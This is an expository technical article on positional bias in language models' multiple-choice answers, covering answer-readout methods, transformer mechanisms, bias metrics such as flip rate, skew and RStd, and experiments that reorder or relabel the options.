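# Positional bias in multiple-choice answering by language models: causes inside the network and remedies

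## What positional bias in multiple-choice answering is

A language model has positional bias if it changes which option it picks in a multiple-choice question when only the order or letters of the options change. Many models also consistently lean towards a certain letter or place in the list.

In a small example from *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, what year the BBC started broadcasting radio. They then asked again with three of the four answer choices in different positions.

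| Letter | First ordering | Second ordering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1917 | 1917 |
| B | 1922 | 1927 |
| C | 1925 | 1922 |
| D | 1927 | 1925 |
| Model's answer | B (1922, right) | B (1927, wrong) |

An option is the text of an answer, such as "1922", as distinct from the letter beside it, and an ordering is an arrangement of the options under the letters. If Llama's answer had depended only on the years, its letter would have changed from B to C when 1922 moved there. Instead, Llama chose B in both orderings and so picked a different year the second time.

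Asking one question in two orderings gives only weak evidence of positional bias, since a model that is unsure between two options might switch after any small change to the prompt. A fuller test puts every option in every position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) does this with cyclic rotations, in which each new ordering shifts the options down one place and moves the last one to the top. A question with K options has K rotations, and across them each option appears in each position exactly once. A four-option question therefore takes four queries, while testing every possible ordering would take 24.

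One example is a school science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it chose heat, then electrical, then solar, then light. In the three orderings it got wrong, heat still received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability, and the option at A received 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Each pair adds up to 1, so the other two options received almost none. A benchmark that used only the original order, with heat at A, would have recorded a correct answer without revealing the bias.

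Options can be reordered without changing the question only if they do not refer to one another. "All of the above", for example, makes no sense as option B. For *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) edited such questions by hand before shuffling the options. They also note that order can affect human test-takers, though typically not by much.

### Putting the question and reading the answer

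The usual prompt is plain text. Ok and colleagues write "Question:" followed by the question, then list each option on its own line with its letter and a full stop, and end with "Answer:". The model continues the text, and evaluators have two main ways of turning the continuation into a choice.

In first-token readout, the evaluator reads the answer from the model's probabilities instead of having it write one. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the evaluator looks up the probabilities of the option letters and takes the highest. This takes one pass through the network and gives graded numbers like the 0.56 and 0.44 above. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used this method for the open models they tested, following what they describe as the mainstream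 evaluation frameworks. It requires access to the probabilities, which they could not get from the commercial GPT-3.5-turbo.

First-token readout can fail when a model answers in a full sentence. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two such failures. The model may begin with "I believe the answer is A", in which case the first token is not an option letter. Or it may write "A possible answer could be C", in which case the method records the article "A" as a choice of option A. The second failure complicates the study of positional bias, because many such misreadings would look the same as a bias towards the letter A.

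The alternative is to let the model write a full answer and then extract its choice from the text. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that simple string matching classified only 55% of written survey answers correctly, while a small model they trained on hand-labelled answers reached 99%. The same team compared written answers with first-token answers on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 41.0% from the text and 34.9% from the first token. For Mixtral 8x7b, they disagreed on 9.0%, with almost no difference in accuracy. The team also shuffled the options of opinion-survey questions ten times, and for five of their six models the written answers varied less than the first-token ones. These models date from 2023, and the gap may well be smaller today.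 Still, some of the bias that first-token studies report probably comes from reading only the first token and would not show up in an ordinary conversation.

A less common approach scores each option by the probability the model assigns to its text. In the version that Alzahrani and colleagues call cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question and a single option, so the order of the options can't bias the answer, but accuracy is usually lower.

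### Letter preference and place preference

Two different biases could produce the BBC result. Llama might tend to output the letter B whatever option it labels, which papers often call token bias. Or it might tend to pick the second option whatever its letter, which they often call position bias.

Reordering only the answer texts cannot distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because the letters stay in place, with A always first and B always second. Every count of how often a model answers A is therefore also a count of how often it picks the first option. Using all 24 orderings instead of four rotations doesn't change this.

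Researchers regularly find biases that could come from either an option's letter or its position. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Its accuracy of 0.840 looked unremarkable, but over 50 questions it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Because D was also the last option, these counts are equally consistent with a preference for the letter and a preference for the last position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four letters and found that some models avoid D, but acknowledges that it can't tell whether they avoid the letter or the position.

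To separate the effect of an option's position from that of its letter, an experimenter has to stop each letter from always marking the same position, for instance by printing the letters out of sequence (so that B labels the first option) or by leaving them out. Either change makes the prompt unusual, and Zheng and colleagues warn that scrambled letters may lower accuracy for that reason alone. But separating the effects can change the conclusion. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a model ranking 15 résumés did best when the matching one came first, where it was always labeled A. When the researchers varied the letter at each position, they attributed most of that advantage to the letter A.

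Researchers disagree about which preference dominates. Zheng and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the option letters, whereas *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) finds that, on legal questions, it comes mainly from the options' positions.

### From the prompt to the letter scores

The two preferences could arise at different points in the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer, first-token readout is computed from the final representation of the last token in the prompt, which here is the colon after "Answer".

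The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state. It passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to it. At the start, the colon's hidden state contains nothing about the BBC or 1922. That information has to come from other tokens, through attention heads.

An attention head computes one vector from the current token (the query, $q$) and one from each token it can draw on (the keys, $k_j$). It compares them and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. For the token at place $i$ in the prompt, the weight on token $j$ is

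$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The head then adds a mixture of information from those tokens, in these proportions, to the current token's hidden state. A head that put nearly all its weight on the "B" in the option list could carry the letter B straight to the colon.

The sum stops at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The colon can still draw on the whole prompt, since all of it comes earlier, but the options can't. The hidden states for option A form without any information about B, C or D, while those for option D can take in all three. So "1922" at B and "1922" at C end up as different hidden states, even though the text is identical.

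Position also enters in a second way, through the position encoding. Most models add one because comparing $q$ with $k_j$ does not itself account for where the two tokens are. Llama and many others rotate both vectors by angles that grow with the token's position, so the comparison depends on the distance between the tokens. Option D is closer to the colon than option A is.

After the attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward network, also called an MLP, which transforms each token separately. Its contribution is $\sum_n m_n v_n$, where the value vectors $v_n$ are fixed after training and $m_n$ is how strongly the current hidden state activates each one. If some $v_n$ pushes the model towards the letter A, it does so whenever it is activated, regardless of which option A labels.

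The model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the colon's final hidden state $h$ and that token's output vector $w$. The letter A's score is $z_A = w_A \cdot h$, and the ratio of the probabilities of A and B is $p_A/p_B = \exp(z_A - z_B)$. A letter preference is then an amount added to one letter's score. For the radiator question, probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 correspond to a score difference of about 0.24, and 0.68 and 0.32 to a difference of about 0.75. Subtracting slightly more than 0.75 from A's score would have corrected all three wrong answers.

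A letter preference could therefore enter as late as this last step. A place preference needs something that varies with place, such as the mask, the position encoding or a head that training has tuned to one part of the list. But the model can only express a place preference by raising a letter's score, so both preferences look the same in the output and researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found information about order sensitivity in the hidden states of models that compare two texts. It trained a simple linear predictor on a hidden state from just before the verdict. Given a single ordering, the predictor was better than measures that ignored the hidden state at predicting whether swapping the texts would change the verdict.

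### Benchmarks, judges and shortlists

Developers and buyers compare models largely by benchmark scores, which can change substantially when the answer options are rearranged. Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2023 on MMLU with every correct answer placed at the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% with all the answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. With the answers at A, it beat GPT-3.5-turbo, which had led it by 14 points in the original order. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on recent models. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst letter was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. These gaps are much smaller than LLaMA-30B's, but differences of a few points often decide a ranking.

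Real benchmarks spread their correct answers over the letters, so the gains and losses from positional bias partly cancel in a model's average score. Rankings can still change, because models have different biases. Ok and colleagues found that 15.4% of model pairs swapped places on a given benchmark across the rotations. Alzahrani and colleagues found that changing the answer order, the letters or the scoring method moved models by up to eight places in a ranking of eleven.

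Other features of the test set-up also affect whether a model answers correctly, and they may matter more than option order. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 open models on 3,679 questions under 26 set-ups, and four different models came first in at least one. Average accuracy was about 75% in the standard set-up, but models answered only 60% of questions correctly in all six orderings, and only 31% correctly under both scoring methods. One method scores written answers and the other uses the probability of the option text, so they are arguably different tests.

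Positional bias also affects decisions that have no answer key. Developers often use a language model to judge between two pieces of text, which amounts to a two-option question. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separated the verdicts of three such judges into a part that depends on the candidate and a part that depends on its position. DeepSeek and Qwen slightly favored the second position but still tracked quality, while Nemotron's verdicts depended mostly on a preference for the first position. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them picked the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first.

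Shopping agents, which choose products for a user, also show the effect. The agent in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) took the first-listed product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products differed little otherwise. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.1% of the time when it was listed eighth and about seven times as often when it was listed first. That study presented the products in a plain list without letters and had the model answer with a product's name, so a preference for certain letters cannot explain the difference.

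## How the bias is measured

The simplest way to look for positional bias is to count how often a model answers with each letter. When a benchmark's options are in their original order, these counts depend on both the model and the positions of the correct answers. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports how often each letter is correct in 2,816 questions from MedMCQA, a medical benchmark. A model that answered all of these questions correctly would give almost the same counts as a model known to be biased.

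| Share of answers | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model on MedMCQA | 33.7% | 26.1% | 21.9% | 18.3% |
| LLaMA-30B on a balanced MMLU sample | 34.6% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 15.8% |

The second row comes from Zheng and colleagues, who drew 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 correct answers at each letter. LLaMA-30B's lean towards A is therefore a real bias, while the perfect model's lean comes from how often A is correct in MedMCQA. An uneven answer key can also hide a bias, since a model that avoided A on MedMCQA might produce even counts.

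One fix is to compare the model's letters with the correct ones. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a chemistry simulator, has 63, 47, 48 and 42 correct answers at A to D and treats those proportions as what an unbiased model would produce. A measure called choice Kullback–Leibler divergence (CKLD) turns the comparison into one number:

$$\text{CKLD} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

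Here $p_i$ is the share of correct answers at letter $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the model's answers there. CKLD is zero when the two match, even if the model gets most questions wrong. It also uses only one ordering of the options, so it can't show whether the model would change its answer if they moved, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) points out.

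If every option of every question appears equally often at every letter, the correct answers are also spread evenly across the letters. Any imbalance in how often the model chooses each letter must then come from the model, not the answer key. Cyclic rotations of the options achieve this balance with the fewest orderings.

### Flip rate, positional skew and pooled SD

Ok and colleagues ask every question in all its rotations and compute three statistics from the answers, none of which needs an answer key.

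The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes across the orderings, so Phi-3-mini's four A answers on the radiator question count as a flip. The positional skew is the standard deviation (SD) of each letter's share of the answers to the questions that flipped, and it is zero if every letter gets the same share. The pooled selection-rate standard deviation, or pooled SD, is the same calculation for the answers to all the questions.

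Suppose a model answers ten questions in four rotations each, giving 40 answers. On six questions it chooses the same option wherever it appears. On one it answers A every time, and on the other three it answers A twice and another letter twice (B, C and D respectively).

| Answers at each letter | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six stable questions | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Four flipping questions | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
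| All ten questions | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |

The rotations place each option at each of the four letters once. On a stable question, the model chooses the same option every time, so the question adds exactly one answer to each letter. Only the flipping questions, where the chosen option changes, can make the totals uneven.

The flip rate is 4/10, or 0.4. The flipping answers have shares of 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, and an even share would be 0.25, so the skew is

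$$\sqrt{\frac{0.375^2 + 3 \times 0.125^2}{4}} \approx 0.217$$

Multiplying the flip rate by the skew gives 0.087. The pooled SD, computed directly from the overall shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, is the same:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2 + 3 \times 0.05^2}{4}} \approx 0.087$$

This always works under balanced orderings. Write $FL$ for the flip rate, $f_r$ for letter $r$'s share of all answers and $g_r$ for its share of the flipping questions' answers. The stable questions make up $1 - FL$ of the total and give each of the $K$ letters an equal share, so

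$$f_r = (1 - FL)\frac{1}{K} + FL \cdot g_r$$

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides leaves

$$f_r - \frac{1}{K} = FL\left(g_r - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Every letter's distance from an even share is thus $FL$ times its distance among the flipping questions alone. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor:

$$\text{pooled SD} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The identity can fail when the orderings aren't balanced. If an option appears at A twice and never at D, a model that always chooses that option will answer A twice and never D, even if it has no positional bias. When Ok and colleagues used random sets of four orderings, the pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth. Subtracting the stable questions' uneven contribution corrects this, and it also doesn't require an answer key.

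### One score, different behavior

A model that rarely flips but leans strongly can get the same pooled SD as one that flips often and leans mildly. Each of these three models answers ten questions in four rotations:

| Flipping questions | Their answers at A, B, C, D | Flip rate | Skew | Pooled SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 0.4 | 0.217 | 0.087 |
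| 8 | 14, 6, 6, 6 | 0.8 | 0.108 | 0.087 |

All three models answer A 16 times and each other letter 8 times. But the order of the options affects the first model on only two questions, where it always answers A, while the third changes its choice on most of the benchmark. Ok and colleagues found a similar pair of results in real models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA (a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning) and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA (a logic benchmark) had nearly the same pooled SD, but from opposite combinations of the two factors.

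A model's choices can also change often with the order of the options even when it has almost no overall preference for any position. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the best of several images for each of 300 prompts, shown in three different orders. It chose the first image 27.3% of the time, close to the 27.8% expected from an even spread. Yet its choice changed with the order on 43.0% of the prompts, which a check for first-image preference alone would have missed.

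A model with zero skew can still have strong position preferences on individual questions. If it always answers A on one question, B on a second, C on a third and D on a fourth, reordering the options changes the content of its answer on all four, but these preferences cancel out and the pooled SD is zero.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any pattern of answers and doesn't identify a cause. A model that picked letters at random would flip on about 98% of four-option questions, with a skew close to zero. The skew also can't separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain places in the list. The two factors are still useful for comparing remedies, since some mainly lower the skew and others mainly lower the flip rate.

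### Accuracy at each letter

Other statistics measure how a model's accuracy depends on the letter of the correct option, and these do need an answer key. The most common is RStd, the standard deviation of recalls, which Zheng and colleagues introduced because letter counts are so sensitive to uneven benchmarks. The recall for A, $r_A$, is the share of questions with the correct option at A that the model answers correctly. With $\bar r$ as the average recall over the letters,

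$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

A perfect model has a recall of 100% at every letter, so its RStd is zero even on MedMCQA. But when the options are in their original order, each letter's recall comes from a different set of questions, and the questions with the answer at D may be harder. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that RStd relies on the correct answers being randomly placed.

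Small benchmarks give noisy estimates of the bias. On PHREEQC-MCQ-200, GPT-5.4's accuracy as an agent ranged from 66.7% to 85.1% depending on which letter was correct. An accuracy of 75% measured on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could explain much of that gap.

A stronger test is to run all the questions with the correct option at A, then again with it at B, and so on, so that the accuracy for each letter is measured on the same questions. The difference between the highest and lowest accuracy is called the placement range. When Zheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-30B on MMLU, the placement range was 27.0 points and the standard deviation of the four accuracies was 9.7 points.

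How much accuracy varies with placement depends heavily on the task as well as the model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* showed models the options of 400 legal questions without the questions themselves. Accuracy varied across the four placements by 52.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.5 points for GPT-5.6.

Under balanced orderings, these statistics also split into the flip rate and a second factor. Let $S$ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every rotation, and $h_j$ its accuracy on the flipping questions when the correct option is at letter $j$. The accuracy at that letter is

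$$A_j = S + FL \cdot h_j$$

Since $S$ is the same for every letter, it has no effect on the spread. RStd becomes $FL$ times the standard deviation of the $h_j$, and the placement range is

$$\max_j A_j - \min_j A_j = FL\left(\max_j h_j - \min_j h_j\right)$$

The $h_j$ lie between 0 and 1, so the placement range can't exceed the flip rate. LLaMA-30B had a range of 27 points, so it changed its choice on at least 27% of the questions.

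The placement range can vary even when the positional skew stays the same. Suppose a model alternates between two options across the four rotations, answering A, C, C and A. The skew is the same whichever option is correct. If one of the two is correct, the model is right when that option is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D, which gives the largest possible placement range. If neither is correct, the model is always wrong and the range is zero. In real models, the skew and the placement range usually rise and fall together, but a remedy can lower the skew and still widen the range.

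### Stable answers and correct answers

Accuracy limits how often a model can flip. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in four rotations with an average accuracy of 95%, which means 20 wrong answers out of 400. Every flipping question includes at least one wrong answer, because a model that chose the correct option every time would not have flipped. So at most 20 questions can have flipped. In general, with $A$ as the average accuracy over the rotations,

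$$FL \le K(1 - A)$$

With four options, a model's accuracy limits its flip rate only when accuracy is above 75%. This matters when comparing strong models with weak ones, because a flip rate of 0.1 is half the maximum for a model with 95% accuracy but a tenth of the maximum for one with 70%. The limit does not fully explain why accurate models flip less, since Ok and colleagues found the same pattern among models whose accuracy was too low for the limit to apply.

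A low flip rate does not imply high accuracy, because a model that chooses the same wrong option in every rotation has a flip rate of zero. In the ten-question example, the flip rate would be 0.4 whether the six stable answers were right or wrong, but accuracy would be at least 60% in the first case and at most 30% in the second. Remedies are therefore hard to judge by flip rate alone, since a remedy can reduce flips by making the model settle on a wrong option.

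Average accuracy has the opposite weakness. In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) point out that a score of 50% could come from a model that is always right on half the questions or from one that is right half the time on every question. They propose "worst accuracy", which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in every tested ordering. On this measure, the first model would score 50% and the second would score zero. "Best accuracy" counts a question if the model answers it correctly in at least one ordering. The sensitivity gap is the difference between best and worst accuracy. This gap is usually larger than the placement range because it uses the best and worst ordering for each question separately.

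### Which orderings to test

The flip rate depends on how many orderings an experimenter tries. In the tests where Ok and colleagues ran all 24 orderings of four options, the average flip rate was 0.472, compared with 0.377 for the four rotations. Some questions that get the same answer under every rotation therefore get a different one under other orderings. Both methods ranked the models almost identically, so rotations seem good enough for comparing models.

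Measuring the bias with only two orderings of the options is less reliable than using more. The fluctuation rate, an older measure, compares answers in the original and reversed orders, so it misses any change that appears only in another ordering. Goliakova and colleagues tested ten models with under 10 billion parameters on 17 tasks. Flip rates calculated from as many orderings as there are options closely predicted the rates from all orderings, but flip rates from two random orderings were much worse predictors. They compared averages over whole tasks, so their results don't show that a few orderings can identify which individual questions will flip.

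The flip rate also treats a question that changes once the same as one that changes every time. *Look at the Text* instead measures the entropy of the chosen options across repeated shuffles:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the share of runs in which the model chose option $i$. Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same option and 2 bits if it chooses each of four options equally often, as Phi-3-mini did on the radiator question.

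Even entropy misses changes in probability that don't alter the choice. If a model gives an option a probability of 0.95 in one ordering and 0.55 in another, it picks that option both times. Guda and colleagues capture such changes with the Permutation Bias Metric, which takes the variance of each option's probability across all orderings and averages it over the options. For a two-option question with those probabilities, the metric would be 0.04. A low value does not by itself show that a model answers well, because a model that always gave every option the same probability would score zero.

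All these measures treat a changed answer as an effect of the changed order. That is reasonable for first-token readout on an open model, where repeating a prompt should give the same probabilities, but commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt. Ok and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on MMLU questions, repeating one ordering to measure this variation. GPT-6 Luna's answer changed on 16.8% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 21.0% when it differed. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, repeating a question changed the answer about as often as reordering it. Luna's flip rate over four rotations was 0.342, but much of that may be due to randomness.

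## Experiments that reorder or relabel the options

Much of the evidence on what causes positional bias comes from experiments in which researchers change one feature of the prompt, such as the order of the options or the letters beside them, and record how the model's answers change. Because researchers need only the prompts and answers, these experiments also work on commercial models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

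### Accuracy swings and uncertainty

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) ran one of the first such experiments in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, testing two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. They measured the sensitivity gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst ordering for each question. The table gives accuracy in the original order, with worst and best accuracy in brackets.

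| Benchmark | Options | GPT-4 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday common sense) | 5 | 84.3% (71.7–94.6) | 72.3% (48.3–91.4) |
| Logical deduction | 3 | 92.3% (84.2–97.3) | 64.0% (24.6–98.7) |
| Abstract algebra | 4 | 57.0% (27.0–80.0) | 33.0% (2.0–72.0) |
| High school chemistry | 4 | 71.9% (48.3–90.1) | 44.8% (16.3–82.8) |
| Professional law | 4 | 66.1% (53.4–78.2) | 48.6% (23.7–74.3) |

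A model with no positional preference could produce a wide range just by guessing. If it guessed independently for each of the six orderings of three options, it would be right at least once on about 91% of questions and right every time on about 0.1%. The ranges therefore show that the answers were unstable, but not that the models favoured any letter or position. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not reliably narrow the ranges.

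Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is uncertain between its leading options and a positional bias favors one of them. In one CSQA question, about what items in shops are even when on sale, the leading options were "overpriced" and "expensive", and both models' answers depended on the order. The conjecture is plausible because a bias that adds 0.5 to one letter's score can overturn a 60–40 preference for another option, where the scores differ by 0.4, but not a 90–10 preference, where they differ by 2.2.

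Neither GPT-4 nor InstructGPT gave usable probabilities, so the evidence for uncertainty was indirect. Accuracy varied more on benchmarks where the models made more errors, and InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on over 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because they might also have answered yes for many questions where order had no effect.

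The placement of the two leading options mattered most. Order had the largest effect when they were first and last, and the smallest when they were next to each other. For GPT-4 on CSQA, moving only these two options produced 62.9% of the full accuracy range. Keeping them next to each other in fixed positions and reordering the rest produced 22.7%. But fixing two of five options leaves only 6 of the 120 possible orderings, so the range would probably have shrunk wherever they were fixed.

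Later studies mostly support the link with uncertainty. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Ok and colleagues' finding, from 41 models and 12 benchmarks, that the flip rate tracks how uncertain a model's output is, while the skew tracks its estimated preference for each letter. It also cites Tamba, who tested four commercial models on every ordering of the options and found statistically detectable positional bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors for a bias to show. The lower limit fits the conjecture less well, since models with lower accuracy should be more uncertain.

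Current models can also show this behavior on questions without a correct answer. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) presented 18 two-option dilemmas in both orders and sampled many answers to each. Anthropic's Opus usually gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the dilemmas, Sonnet on 9, Haiku on 1 and GPT-5.5 on none. Averaging over the two orders hides this, because a model that answers A both times appears evenly split between the options. On one dilemma, 26 of Haiku's 40 responses were refusals or hedges, and a loose extraction rule made the model look biased by recording these as letters. The experiment doesn't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position.

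### Shuffling and removing the letters

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also didn't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because they moved the option texts and left the letters in order. Zheng and colleagues raised this objection and designed experiments to tell the two preferences apart. They began with the MMLU test described earlier, in which every correct answer has the same letter.

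| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Vicuna-33B | 57.0% | 59.5% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 44.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

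The letter a model favours differs from model to model, and even between Falcon-40B and the version of it trained to follow instructions. One possible cause is that some letters are correct more often in the training text. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models also distribute the correct answers unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions, so text generated by models could add to such an imbalance. But Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among LLaMA models of different sizes trained on the same data. The preference can also change with the prompt. LLaMA-30B avoided C when the prompt contained no solved examples but favoured it when the prompt contained five.

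To separate the two preferences, they shuffled the letters, so that a place preference averages out when the researcher compares accuracy by letter. In another version they removed the letters and had the model choose an option's text, which leaves only place to prefer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave these results, with RStd calculated across places when there are no letters:

| Prompt | RStd, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
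|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling barely changed RStd on MMLU or on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, whereas removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Both results suggest a preference for letters. Most of the 20 models that Zheng and colleagues tested also became less biased without letters, although LLaMA-30B, Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B remained strongly biased.

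Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B were exceptions. When the letters were removed, their RStd rose slightly on MMLU and ARC and fell only on CSQA. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the letter and place preferences may counteract each other. For example, if a letter preference adds 0.5 to the score of A and a place preference subtracts 0.4 from the score of the first option, the first option gains only 0.1 when the letters are in order. Without the letters it loses 0.4, so the bias looks larger even though the place preference hasn't changed.

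### Naming a letter or writing out an option

Removing the letters also changes how the model answers, which weakens the inference from the drop in RStd. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out its chosen option instead of naming a letter. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues compared the probability of each option's text, adjusted for length. An option's wording strongly affects that probability and could hide a small effect of its position. A model might therefore favor certain positions when it names letters but show no such preference when it scores text.

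Accuracy also fell when the letters were removed, which suggests that the task had changed. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite average losses of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CSQA from Zheng and colleagues' experiments. Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss to the different way of answering.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, varied the option labels and the answer format separately. They built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four options, also made of random words, and they marked one as correct at random. Nothing in a question indicates its answer, so a model should score about 25%. They tested 13 open models, marking the options with either letters or identical dashes and asking for either a letter or the full text of an option.

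Every prompt began with five solved examples. When Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answers to one position, they did the same in the examples, so a model could score well by copying the pattern. When the options were labelled with letters and the models answered with a letter, every model averaged at least 40%, and some consistently scored around 95%. GPT-OSS's reasoning explicitly mentioned the examples' answers. In the original random arrangement, which had no pattern to copy, all the models scored around 25%.

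Asking models to write out the full text of an option reduced this effect more than replacing the option letters with dashes did. Six of the 13 models fell close to chance when they had to write out the text with the letters still printed, and eight did when dashes also replaced the letters. Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B still scored far above chance when the options had dashes but the answer was a letter.

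The low RStd in Zheng and colleagues' experiment may therefore be due more to the new way of answering than to the missing letters. This is still consistent with a letter preference, because a model that has to write "heat" never outputs a letter, so a tendency to output A can't affect its answer, whether or not the prompt prints an A. NonsenseQA also measures mainly how readily models copy from examples, whereas Zheng and colleagues' main tests included no examples.

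Nowak and colleagues compared dashes and full-text answers with the standard format on five real benchmarks. On average, the variance of accuracy across placements fell to about a third of its value under the standard format. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, they didn't alter the examples and the variance still roughly halved, so copying can't explain the whole improvement. The change made almost no difference on average for MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and Llama-3.1-8B's variance rose on three of the five benchmarks.

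### Reversing letters and order separately

A cleaner comparison has the model name a letter every time. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, did this with three kinds of reversal. Applied to the radiator question, their prompts would look like this:

| Original | Letters reversed | Order reversed | Texts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. heat | D. heat | D. electrical | A. electrical |
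| B. light | C. light | C. solar | B. solar |
| C. solar | B. solar | B. light | C. light |
| D. electrical | A. electrical | A. heat | D. heat |

Reversing the letters gives each option a new letter but leaves it in place. Reversing the order moves each option together with its letter. Reversing only the texts changes each option's letter and place, as ordinary reordering does. A model that always answered A would choose heat in the original prompt and when the order was reversed, and electrical in the other two prompts. One that always took the first option would choose heat in the original prompt and when the letters were reversed, and electrical in the other two.

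Another advantage of this design over shuffling is that the letters run from D to A both when only the letters change and when only the order of the options changes. If that unusual sequence confuses a model, it should do so in both cases.

Wei and colleagues tested three commercial models and three Llama 2 chat models. The table gives the share of MMLU questions on which each reversal changed the chosen option.

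| Model | Letters reversed | Order reversed | Texts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0% | 32.1% | 36.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.2% | 31.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.5% | 66.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 38.9% | 39.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 55.1% | 49.6% | 42.6% |

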